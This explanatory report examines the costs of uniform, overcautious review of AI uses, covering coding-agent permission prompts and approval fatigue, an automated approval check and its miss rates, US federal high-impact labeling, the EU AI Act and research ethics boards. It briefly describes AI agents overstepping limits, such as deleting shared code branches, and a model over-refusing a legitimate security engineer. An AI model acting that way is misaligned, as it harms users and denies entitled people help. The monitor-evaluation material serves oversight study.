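# The costs of overcautious AI oversight when reviewers cannot tell trivial uses from dangerous ones

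## What review of AI uses involves and how it goes wrong

Many organisations require someone to approve an AI system's task or action before it goes ahead. This report calls all such approvers review bodies, whether they are a university committee, a government official, a company's safety team or a programmer at a keyboard. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) argues that a reviewer who has to approve five of an AI coding assistant's actions a day protects better than one who has to approve five hundred. Turan expects most people to assume the opposite, because the second reviewer checks more actions. But Turan argues that by the three-hundredth routine request a person is tired and in the habit of clicking "approve", so a harmful action late in the stream goes through, while the reviewer with five requests reads each one. Turan's evidence comes from a simulated reviewer, not a study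 of real ones.

The trouble is worse when reviewers cannot tell in advance which requests matter. They then often give every case the same heavy review whatever its likely risk, a habit called uniform scrutiny. Mission creep, in which a review body takes on cases and questions outside its original job, adds to the load.

### Where AI uses come up for review

Committees in companies and universities mostly review AI uses on paper. Purdue University requires approval from its Data Ethics Committee for any AI use that draws on Purdue data or makes decisions on people's behalf. The applicant describes the tool in an online form, and any outside vendor fills in a questionnaire. The committee uses these to judge legal compliance, privacy, bias, accessibility, security and who is responsible if something goes wrong. It aims to decide on low-risk tools, such as writing assistants, within five business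 days. A tool that closely resembles an approved one takes up to two weeks, and medium- and high-risk tools wait for a monthly meeting. Applicants can appeal a refusal by sending more documents or changing their plan. The committee has found that most vendors make many claims without supplying evidence, so it is often judging the seller's own account of the product.

Other universities divide the work differently. Georgia Tech's *AI Tool Approval Standard* (2026) combines decision trees for routine requests with named experts in fields such as cybersecurity, procurement and privacy. Under Kennesaw State University's *Standard Operating Procedure*, an intake reviewer checks that a proposal is complete, a committee evaluates its risk, autonomy and financial impact, and the provost makes the final decision.

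The volume is much higher in a large company. Teams at Microsoft submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review between July 2025 and June 2026, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. More than 450 cases in the same period went through a closer review of what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses. A use qualifies if it could foreseeably affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

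Government bodies start from legal risk classes. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the rules for US federal agencies in a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. Its central class is high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. Some categories of use count as high-impact unless an official notifies the agency's chief AI officer in writing that a particular use does not fit the definition. Officials decide whether a use is high-impact and, if it is, whether to accept its risks. For a high-impact use, they look at test results and an impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, expected benefit, data and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement, with written reasons, but an agency must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

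The EU's AI Act has four levels of risk, and the European Commission gives social scoring as one example of the practices it bans. High-risk AI systems are allowed but carry the heaviest duties. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk fields. According to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, providers must register these systems in an EU database, and public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using one. These duties do not yet apply to stand-alone systems in those fields, because EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 to move the date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

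The reviewer can also be an ordinary user. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, for instance by running commands or editing files. Many agents ask permission before they act. The user sees the proposed command and can allow or refuse it, and can often turn off such requests in future. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which draws on 290 incident reports, found that these requests show the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

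*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a user who must pursue a goal with an agent while also judging its accuracy, the safety of each step and the possible consequences. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, face dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day and approve 97% of the requests. As Anthropic acknowledges, most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

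Safety teams inside AI companies make decisions before and after a release. Microsoft reported under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that models with high or critical risk get further review and extra safeguards, and that it will pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough. After release, safety teams rely on reports and logs. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases.

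Some of these teams also build automated reviewers. Anthropic's engineers keep a log of incidents in which an agent went further than its user intended, for example by deleting branches of code from a shared server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check they designed that can approve actions in the user's place. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and allows or blocks each action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive excuse could distort the verdict. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, trigger escalation to a human reviewer.

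### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A reviewer can miss a dangerous case or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. To judge how much to trust a warning, one also needs the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous, and the precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. If dangerous cases are rare, even a check that is good at spotting them can have very low precision.

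If 10 of 10,000 AI uses are dangerous, the base rate is 0.1%. A check that flags 90% of the dangerous uses and 10% of the harmless ones would catch 9 dangerous uses, miss 1, and also flag 999 of the 9,990 harmless uses. The reviewer would receive 1,008 flags, of which 9 are correct. The check's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, would be about 0.9%.

The general formula is

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

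where b is the base rate, d is the share of dangerous cases that the check flags, and f is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Changing one number at a time shows where the problem lies.

| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| The check flags every dangerous use | 10 | 999 | 1.0% |
| The check flags 1% of harmless uses, not 10% | 9 | about 100 | 8.3% |
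| 100 of the 10,000 uses are dangerous, not 10 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |

Detecting every dangerous use would barely improve the odds that a given flag is right. Those odds improve much more when the check raises fewer false alarms or is applied to a group of uses in which danger is more common. The flags are informative even in the original example, where a flagged use is about nine times as likely to be dangerous as a use picked at random. But a reviewer will still read, on average, more than a hundred harmless flagged cases for each dangerous one.

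Reducing false alarms usually means missing more dangerous actions. Anthropic measured this with a fast filter followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the slower check added, the system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. At the base rate in the example, adding the check would raise the share of blocked actions that were dangerous from about 1% to about 17%, but the system would miss roughly one more in every ten dangerous actions. The estimate of misses is rough because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, while the estimate of false alarms is based on 10,000 actions.

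### What it costs to examine everything closely

Uniform scrutiny has four main costs: benefits lost or delayed, evasion, dangerous cases that tired reviewers miss, and false assurance.

Review delays harmless uses as well as dangerous ones. The State University of New York at Plattsburgh tells applicants, in *Requesting Review of an AI Tool or AI Use Case*, not to begin a proposed use while review is pending. Some US federal agencies held back from using AI in hiring before any review had found a problem, because they assumed that every such use was high-impact, according to Starr's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Starr, chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, argues that when agencies hold back, applicants wait or take other jobs and managers go without staff. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, but Starr does not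 estimate how many of those days AI would save, so the figure does not show how much delay caution has caused.

People also bypass burdensome checks. Of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users switch on because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't measure how common automatic approval is. In Anthropic's usage data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests turned off.

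Users who leave the requests on may stop reading them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named this problem, called approval fatigue, as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. They may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated check. Even so, the true rate could be much higher and the human check would still be unreliable.

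False assurance is harder to notice, because a record full of approvals looks the same whether or not anyone read the requests. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that review can become reflexive under heavy load and that the failure can go unnoticed for a long time before any harm occurs. Meanwhile, an organisation may give its AI systems more freedom because it believes a person is checking them.

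### The danger of reviewing too lightly

However, lighter review may let a dangerous use through, as the check does once in the example of 10,000 uses. Carefully reviewing every use would catch it, but would mean reviewing 8,991 more harmless ones. If the missed use could destroy a hospital's records, that extra work may well be justified, and a review body that counts only wasted hours will reach the wrong answer. This assumes that the reviewer stays careful through all 10,000 uses. A reviewer who overlooks more than one in ten of the dangerous uses will find fewer than the nine that a careful reviewer would find by reading only the flagged cases.

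In August 2026 OPM relied on a similar assumption when it advised federal agencies that several common uses of AI, including support for evaluating job applicants, are generally not high-impact. It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic behind an AI system's output supplies the justification for the decision, so the output is not the decision's principal basis. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Anex-Ries pointed out that a tool that assesses and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets a job, yet may escape the required testing and monitoring under OPM's reading. OPM's argument works if officials examine the material themselves. But if they have hundreds of applications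 and mostly accept the tool's recommendations, those recommendations determine much of the outcome without the safeguards.

The high-impact label does not forbid a use, and OPM and Anex-Ries agree on this, according to FedScoop. Under OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, agencies can go ahead once they have the minimum safeguards in place, or they can ask for a waiver. Anthropic now lets its automated check replace most requests for approval, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

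## Why trivial and dangerous AI uses are hard to tell apart

OPM and Anex-Ries disagree about a kind of tool they both understand. Review bodies often know much less about the use they are reviewing, and the tool's name rarely helps. An employee may use the same AI assistant to check spelling and to summarise a benefit claim. A spelling mistake wastes a few seconds, but if the summary is wrong, the claimant could lose their income.

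### The same technique in different settings

US government records contain many pairs of similar AI tools that carry different risks. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 everyday uses, such as scheduling meetings and drafting documents, that agencies can report together instead of one by one, unless a particular use is high-impact. Agencies have classed technically similar tools as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

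| Technique | Everyday use on OMB's list | Use that an agency classed as high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising text | Picking out the key points of a long report | Summarising clinical data at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) |
| Face recognition | Unlocking a phone | Identifying people whom Homeland Security agents photograph |
| Security software | Managing security controls on computer systems | Detecting unusual behaviour at VA, with automated enforcement |

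The risk of an AI use depends on who relies on the output and what happens to them if it is wrong, but forms often leave this out. In its inventory form, OMB asks every agency what problem a system should solve, what it produces and whether it involves personal information. But OMB asks about potential impacts only for deployed uses that the agency has already classed as high-impact. Agencies may ask about harm in their own internal reviews, but an outsider can't tell from the inventory whether a "not high-impact" label is right.

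Sometimes a request doesn't reveal the person's intention. A hospital's security engineer might ask an AI model for code that exploits a known flaw, to find out whether intruders could reach the patient records. An intruder could ask for the same code in the same words. Only the engineer has the hospital's permission, but the intruder can falsely claim to have it. A model that refuses both requests stops the intruder but also denies the engineer legitimate help, which is a case of over-refusal.

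A use can also change after a reviewer has approved it. OPM gives the example of software that analyses completed hiring records to measure how long hiring takes or how well assessments work. No one's application depends on the result. If a manager later uses the same output in a decision about a particular person, OPM treats that as a new use that needs its own assessment. The software has not changed, so a reviewer has no reason to look again unless the manager reports the new use.

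### How OMB defines high impact

Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), a use is high-impact only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect." That effect must be on at least one of the following: civil rights and privacy; access to things like jobs, housing and credit; access to critical government services; health and safety; public safety and critical infrastructure; or strategic assets such as classified information.

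OMB presumes that 15 categories of AI use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, detecting fraud in government services, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets a federal job. If an official rebuts the presumption, the agency's chief AI officer can overrule that decision at any time. But OMB applies the presumption only to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an official can rebut it just by concluding that a tool is not a principal basis.

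M-25-21's list of definitions doesn't include "principal basis". Human oversight doesn't settle whether a use is high-impact either, since OMB allows for that finding whether or not a person oversees the decision. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB warns that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, but it requires the safeguards only when the AI's advice is a principal basis for what the agency does.

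Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. She told FedScoop that this is a much easier line to draw (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). It would probably make uses easier to classify, but reviewers would have to examine many more harmless ones, such as a search tool that helps an official find the right file.

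### What agencies reported for 2025

The federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies classed 445, or 12%, as high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, rebuilt from OMB's data file, gives the same totals and lists another 110 uses as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", separate from the 445. Agencies therefore exempted at least about a fifth of the uses that fell into OMB's presumed high-impact categories.

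The 12% is not a base rate of dangerous uses, because a high-impact use may be safe and the inventory leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most everyday uses.

GovExec reported that the inventory grew by 105% and FedScoop reported nearly 70%, because they compared the same 2025 total with different totals for 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, one day after the deadline. By 23 January 2025, OMB had added 376 uses from the departments of Justice, Transportation and Education and the National Credit Union Administration, raising the total to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The 105% figure compares the full 2025 list with the incomplete December list. Growth from the January list was 69%.

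Even 69% overstates the growth in AI use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed how it reports research projects and had not made a major change in how much AI it uses. Without NASA, the total grew by about 51%.

Agencies also differ widely in how many of their AI uses they consider risky. The 2024 figures in this table use the Biden administration's category of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, which was later replaced by the category "high-impact AI."

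| Agency | All uses, 2024 | Rights- or safety-impacting, 2024 | All uses, 2025 | High-impact, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 | 367 | 215 |
| Justice | 240 | 124 | 314 | 114 |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 | 238 | 55 |
| Energy | 79 | 3 | 340 | 29 |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 | 447 | 2 |
| NASA | 18 | 0 | 425 | 1 |
| All agencies | 2,133 | 351 | 3,611 | 445 |

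Some of the variation comes from differences in the agencies' work. VA runs hospitals, and NASA says most of its systems are still in research. The Department of Health and Human Services has the largest inventory but only two high-impact uses, which is harder to explain. Agencies also seem to use different thresholds for what counts as high-impact. VA's high-impact list includes a voice bot for its call centres, and the Department of Labor's only high-impact use is a tool that removes personal information.

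### Whether a lower label corrects an error or escapes a duty

The label began to matter much more on 3 April 2026, the deadline for meeting OMB's minimum safeguards. Several agencies changed labels around that date.

The clearest example comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research centre in Tennessee. The department had listed two of the laboratory's Microsoft products as high-impact: Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant built into office programs such as Word and Outlook, and Copilot Studio, which lets staff build AI agents. In its April inventory, the department changed both to "not high-impact", which exempted them from the safeguards, according to FedScoop. The department did not answer FedScoop's request for comment.

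The change probably corrected an error for the office assistant. Drafting text and summarising reports are both on OMB's list of everyday uses, and giving them the same review as a tool that helps diagnose cancer would make little sense. Copilot Studio is a harder case because its risk depends on what people build with it. Staff could make a harmless agent that answers questions about the canteen, or one that could cause harm by recommending who may enter a secure building. Clearing the product once is reasonable only if someone also checks the agents that staff make.

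Another Energy Department entry suggests that officials themselves were confused. Los Alamos National Laboratory has a tool that searches documents for lessons learned, and the department lists it as not high-impact. Yet its chief AI officer formally waived the independent review that only high-impact uses need.

Other agencies varied in how much reason they gave to trust their changes. NASA identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then decided after assessing them that they did not meet the definition. It reports that all of its uses went through an impact assessment. The Environmental Protection Agency downgraded a records management system while it was still checking the status of its AI uses, and FedScoop reports no reason for the change. VA kept the high-impact label on four uses but retired them or moved them back to development. That also ended the duty to apply the safeguards,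 but it took the tools out of service, as OMB intended.

Many of the agencies that exempted the 110 uses said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for the Brookings Institution, called that definition "extremely narrow". Friedler thought the wording might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Neither showed that a particular exemption was wrong, and some of the 110 may well be tools that officials hardly rely on.

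#### The personnel office's test for hiring tools

Under OPM's August 2026 memorandum, a hiring tool becomes high-impact if officials approve its output without reading the application, or merely repeat its reasons in the file. A tool that scores candidates by a method no one can trace is also high-impact. The same résumé-screening tool can therefore be high-impact or not, depending on how officials use it.

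OPM's advice is therefore stricter than a general exemption for hiring software. An agency has to document its reasoning, keep the original applications available to the official and test the tool's accuracy on samples. Rules on veterans' preference, disability access and privacy apply however the use is labeled. OPM says that these are its own views and that OMB's memorandum prevails if the two conflict.

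The label still depends on how officials behave once the tool is running, which paperwork written in advance cannot show. OPM's model form has the agency promise to reconsider if an audit shows that the review isn't working as described, but that helps only if someone does the audit. An agency could make a better case for a lower label with records of how often its officials disagreed with the tool and why. If they almost never disagree, the tool may be very accurate, or the officials may have stopped reading its output.

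#### The fraud pilot at the Small Business Administration

Managers at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, disagreed with their inspector general about whether an AI pilot was high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a $300,000 contract that the SBA signed in January 2026 with Palantir, a data analysis company, for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. The pilot was missing from the SBA's inventory. When the inspector general's staff asked about it, managers said it was not high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general concluded in September that the pilot appeared to meet OMB's definition of high-impact.

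The inspector general has a strong argument under M-25-21, because fraud detection in government services is one of the 15 categories of AI use it presumes to be high-impact. The SBA's managers might have had a defence if investigators looked at every flagged loan afresh. But they would have needed to make that case in writing, and the inspector general found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses.

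OMB exempts small, short pilots from the safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them. That exemption became harder to rely on in July, when SBA (2026) announced a new phase that formalized the pilot and would help investigate and prosecute fraud. Of all these cases, this one looks most like an agency failing to meet a duty, whether deliberately or through neglect. The SBA has since accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better way to identify high-impact uses.

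GAO (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the SBA's agency-wide pause on AI was still in force in April 2026, with exceptions for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. So the agency was holding back ordinary uses of AI during the same months that it left out of its inventory a tool that could lead to prosecutions.

### How the EU draws the line

US agencies classify each use they make of a tool, while the EU's AI Act classifies a tool mostly by the purpose for which its provider sells it. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already covers and that an outside body must check before sale, as with many medical devices. A system is also normally high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight fields, including employment and education.

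Article 6(3) then filters out Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. To qualify, a system must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
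- prepare material for an assessment.

A provider cannot use the filter for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or work performance. A provider that relies on the filter must document its reasons.

"Materially influence" is a lower bar than "principal basis". Suppose a tool assesses job applicants from their personal data, and a manager reads every application before deciding. OPM would usually not consider the tool high-impact, since the manager's own review justifies the decision. The EU Act would usually treat it as high-risk because it profiles people.

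Companies found the Act hard to apply even before it became law. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, sorted 106 business uses of AI under a draft of the Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Lawmakers later changed the text, so the study doesn't measure how clear the rules are now.

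The European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 6, published in May 2026, cover general-purpose tools. According to the law firm Matheson (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them only in the terms of service is not enough. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says that a disclaimer fails if the provider's marketing or examples encourage the uses it forbids, and that a provider should list every use it intends.

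This makes it harder for a company to sell a tool for hiring while denying that it is one. But it could place the Act's heaviest duties on the provider of an AI office assistant whose customers use it only to tidy their emails, because the provider advertised it for everything. A provider can avoid those duties by ruling out high-risk uses clearly and everywhere. If a customer then uses the assistant to rank job applicants, the customer takes on the provider's duties.

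Lawyers were still working from the draft in June 2026, so companies that classified their systems then risked having to reclassify them under a final version. The delay to the high-risk rules gives them more time. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the deadline for AI that is part of a regulated product is now August 2028, about eight months later than for stand-alone systems. The obligations for the eight Annex III fields stay the same, so companies must still decide which systems they apply to.

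### Missing facts and real disagreement

More information would settle some of these cases. If the Department of Energy explained why it changed the Copilot labels and what Oak Ridge's staff have built with Copilot Studio, most reviewers could probably agree on the right label. The SBA could show what happens to a borrower after the software flags a loan. Some of appliedAI's unclassified systems may have needed only a fuller description.

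Other disputes would continue even if everyone had all the facts. OPM and Anex-Ries could watch the same official use the same hiring tool for a month and still disagree about whether it needs safeguards, because they disagree about how much influence over someone's job is too much. People who judge the actions of AI agents similarly disagree about how risky a given action is.

A review body can find out why a use is hard to classify by giving two reviewers the same file. If they disagree because each is guessing at something the file leaves out, the body should ask the applicant for it. If they agree on the facts but still choose different labels, more paperwork from the applicant will not help, and someone with the authority has to decide where the threshold lies.

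## Why uncertain review bodies examine everything closely

Someone who has to set a threshold for review can start by comparing the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. The comparison needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that a case is dangerous
- L, the loss if a dangerous case gets through
- d, the chance that a review catches the danger
- R, the cost of the review.

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the organisation pays R and still risks the dangers that the reviewer overlooks, which adds an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L. A review is worth its cost when R + p × (1 − d) × L is less than p × L, which simplifies to

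p × L × d > R

Suppose missing a dangerous case does 1,000 times as much harm as reviewing one. A reviewer who catches every danger should review any case with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. For a reviewer who catches only half the dangers, the threshold doubles to 0.2%.

This rule doesn't always lead to uniform scrutiny. A well-informed reviewer would put an assistant that checks spelling far below the threshold and one that summarises benefit claims well above it. But a reviewer who cannot tell the two uses apart has to give them the same p, the base rate for all cases. That reviewer can only review everything or nothing, and the rule favours reviewing everything when a miss would be harmful enough.

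A review body with some ability to sort cases may still examine everything closely. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 AI uses were dangerous, and a check flagged 1,008 uses, including 9 of the dangerous ones. The table shows the net benefit of reviewing all the uses or only the flagged ones, assuming that reviewers catch every dangerous use they examine and that the check costs nothing.

| Loss from one miss | Net benefit of reviewing all 10,000 uses | Net benefit of reviewing the 1,008 flagged uses |
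|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 × R | 0 | 7,992 × R |
| 10,000 × R | 90,000 × R | 88,992 × R |
| 100,000 × R | 990,000 × R | 898,992 × R |

If a miss costs as much as 1,000 reviews, reviewing every use only breaks even, and reviewing only the flagged uses is much better. If a miss costs as much as 10,000 reviews, it is slightly better to review the 8,992 unflagged uses as well, to find the one dangerous use among them.

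### When nobody can undo the harm

Reviewing everything makes most sense when the possible harm is irreversible. A committee that wrongly holds up a harmless study can approve it next month, but it cannot bring back a participant who has died. While the committee waits, it can learn more and still approve or reject the study.

The harm from missing a dangerous use can also be so large that the threshold for review falls below any probability a reviewer could estimate. If a miss is a million times as bad as having to do one review, the reviewer should examine every case with more than a one-in-a-million chance of danger. No one can read an application and tell a risk of one in a million from a risk of one in ten million. The applicant may know more about the risk, but wants approval and so has a reason to understate it.

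Two deaths in US medical research show why reviewers worry. Nicole Wan died in a University of Rochester study in 1996 after an accidental overdose of lidocaine, an anaesthetic, during an airway examination. Jesse Gelsinger died after joining a gene therapy trial, and investigators found in 1999 that the researchers had not fully explained the known risks. Both cases appear in a proposal by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants to let researchers choose which board reviews their work.

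Gelsinger's trial did have oversight, however. According to IFP, the reviewers were mostly the university's own staff, the lead researcher had a financial interest in a company that stood to benefit, and the university relied on that company for funding. Nobody corrected breaches of the trial's plan. A large L justifies a review only if d is also reasonably high, and sending the same reviewers more studies would not have made them more independent.

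### Who pays for a review

The rule also depends on R including everyone's lost time. Reviewers tend to count only their own hours, but the applicant loses time as well, and so does anyone who would have benefited from the project. Suppose a reviewer spends one day on a case and the wait takes the equivalent of 19 more from other people. If missing a dangerous case would lose the equivalent of 1,000 days, a reviewer who counts only their own day will review anything with more than a 0.1% chance of danger. Counting all 20 days raises the threshold to 2%. Reviewing a case between those two thresholds loses more time than it saves on average, but the reviewer doesn't see the loss.

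Sometimes the organisation doesn't count the reviewer's time either. A study of the cost of US research ethics boards, led by Jeremy Sugarman, found that 43% of the institutions surveyed did not pay the faculty members and others who served on them. *IRB costs are greater than previous estimates* reports that Sugarman's group still valued those hours, at a median of $219,349 per board, because members could have spent them on other work.

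R also changes with the number of cases. Each extra review takes time from other files in the queue and uses up reviewers' attention, which lowers d for the cases that follow. Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, analysed 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses and found that high workload and thin staffing lengthened approval times. A body that decides each case separately, as if R were fixed, can therefore conduct far too many reviews even though each looked worthwhile.

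Between 60% and 65% of the new studies that one university's board reviewed in 2018 had no funding, according to a university audit covered by The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper. They shared a first-come, first-served queue with studies of experimental drugs, so patients with untreatable conditions, who might already be in hospital, may have to wait. Unfunded research can still be risky, but arrival order is a poor guide to which applications need attention first.

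Delay can do irreversible harm. IFP cites an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988, caused several thousand deaths because patients went without an effective treatment. Any such estimate depends on how quickly doctors would have adopted the treatment, and IFP acknowledges that no one can measure the harm from slow review precisely. But the possibility that delay causes deaths weakens the argument that waiting is always safe, and it means R can also include deaths when a trial might save lives.

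### How US research boards became cautious

The best-documented example of these pressures is the institutional review board (IRB), a US committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. The first boards date from the 1960s and dealt with medical and biological research, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Boards that oversee human-subject research need overhaul*. They followed several scandals over harmful, federally funded experiments.

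Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974 in response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Five years later, a national commission's Belmont Report named three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In 1991, 15 federal agencies adopted shared regulations known as the Common Rule.

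These regulations allow lighter review for less risky studies. An exempt study, such as an anonymous survey, needs only an administrative check. Other studies with no more than minimal risk can receive an expedited review, and riskier ones go to a meeting of the full board. The regulations define minimal risk by comparison with the harm and discomfort of daily life or a routine examination.

For years, unpaid professors did most of the reviewing, and federal officials had little money to supervise them. That changed after Wan's death and other scandals of the late 1990s. Between 1998 and 2002, the federal health department suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities, including Duke and Johns Hopkins, because their boards had not followed the rules. In IFP's account, universities feared for their own funding, so they hired full-time staff to make sure their paperwork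 would satisfy an inspector.

### The causes named in the Illinois White Paper

In late 2005, scholars at the University of Illinois, many of whom had served on its institutional review board (IRB), published *Improving the System for Protecting Human Subjects*, usually called the Illinois White Paper. The paper argued that mission creep had overloaded IRBs with harmless studies, at the expense of the medical research that most needed their attention.

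One cause was that federal officials had defined "research", "harm" and "risk" so loosely that each board had to work out what the terms meant for a survey or an interview. IRB Advisor's *Mission Creep* (2006) gives the example of a board that wanted to review a study of taped speeches in Ronald Reagan's presidential library, because Reagan was still alive and the regulations protect living people. Another board required an anthropologist to get written consent from members of a tribe who could not read.

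A later paper, *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* (Walch-Patterson, 2020), supports this part of the White Paper. It explains that some minimal-risk studies went to full boards partly because reviewers found the regulations "vague and difficult" to apply. A 2018 revision tried to reduce this problem by widening the exemptions.

The White Paper also blamed fear of a shutdown. A careless interview might embarrass one person for an afternoon, but if federal officials find that the board broke the rules, they can stop research across the whole university. The board's L then includes the loss of every other study on campus, so even a tiny chance of trouble seems to justify a full review. This caution is only partly selfish, because a shutdown would also interrupt trials that patients depend on. But the size of that loss comes from the penalty and has little to do with how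 dangerous the interview is.

Fear of lawsuits has a similar effect. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research*, which covers research on putting proven treatments into practice, warns that concerns about local liability can lead boards to apply unnecessary standards. Administrators also have their own jobs to protect. Joan Sieber, who edited a journal on research ethics, said in *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review* that an institution in trouble would fire the board's administrator first, since that person usually lacks a professor's job security. Delaying a harmless survey by three months is unlikely to put the administrator's job at risk.

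Finally, the White Paper argued that federal auditors rewarded paperwork. Auditors most often cited boards for poor or missing written procedures and poor minutes. An auditor can quickly check whether a board kept minutes, but judging whether it reached a sound decision takes expertise and time. Frequent complaints about records give boards a reason to put paperwork first, though they don't prove that boards reviewed research badly.

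Good records are still useful, because no one can check a board's reasoning without them. C.K. Gunsalus, the lawyer who chaired the Illinois group, worried that boards would count signatures on consent forms and never ask whether participants understood what they had agreed to.

The White Paper also questions how much review the one bad case in a thousand can justify. Under the break-even rule, that depends on the harm the case could do. A thousand careful reviews are probably worth the effort if a drug could kill someone, but they are not if the worst outcome is a tactless question in an interview about local history.

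### What the reviews cost

Review times differ greatly between institutions. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) covers decisions from July to September 2026, and UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, published monthly figures for 2024. The table gives the median number of days from submission to a decision.

| Institution and period | Full board | Expedited | Exempt |
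|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boston University, July to September 2026 | 22 | 5 | 7 |
| UT Southwestern, December 2024 | 65 | 51 | 22 |

December was an unusually slow month for expedited reviews at UT Southwestern, where the median had been between 24 and 39 days over the previous year. UT Southwestern and Boston University also review different mixes of studies, so the gap in their review times doesn't show that one board is more careful or less efficient. The slowest full-board review at Boston University took 109 days, but the median was 22 days, so IRB review doesn't have to take months.

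Boston's researchers seem mostly content with the review board. In a survey covering 92 studies in the first half of 2026, researchers rated the review time as acceptable in 91% of responses and agreed in 98% that the board had focused on protecting participants. The university sends the survey only after the board has made a decision, so the results exclude anyone who gave up before then.

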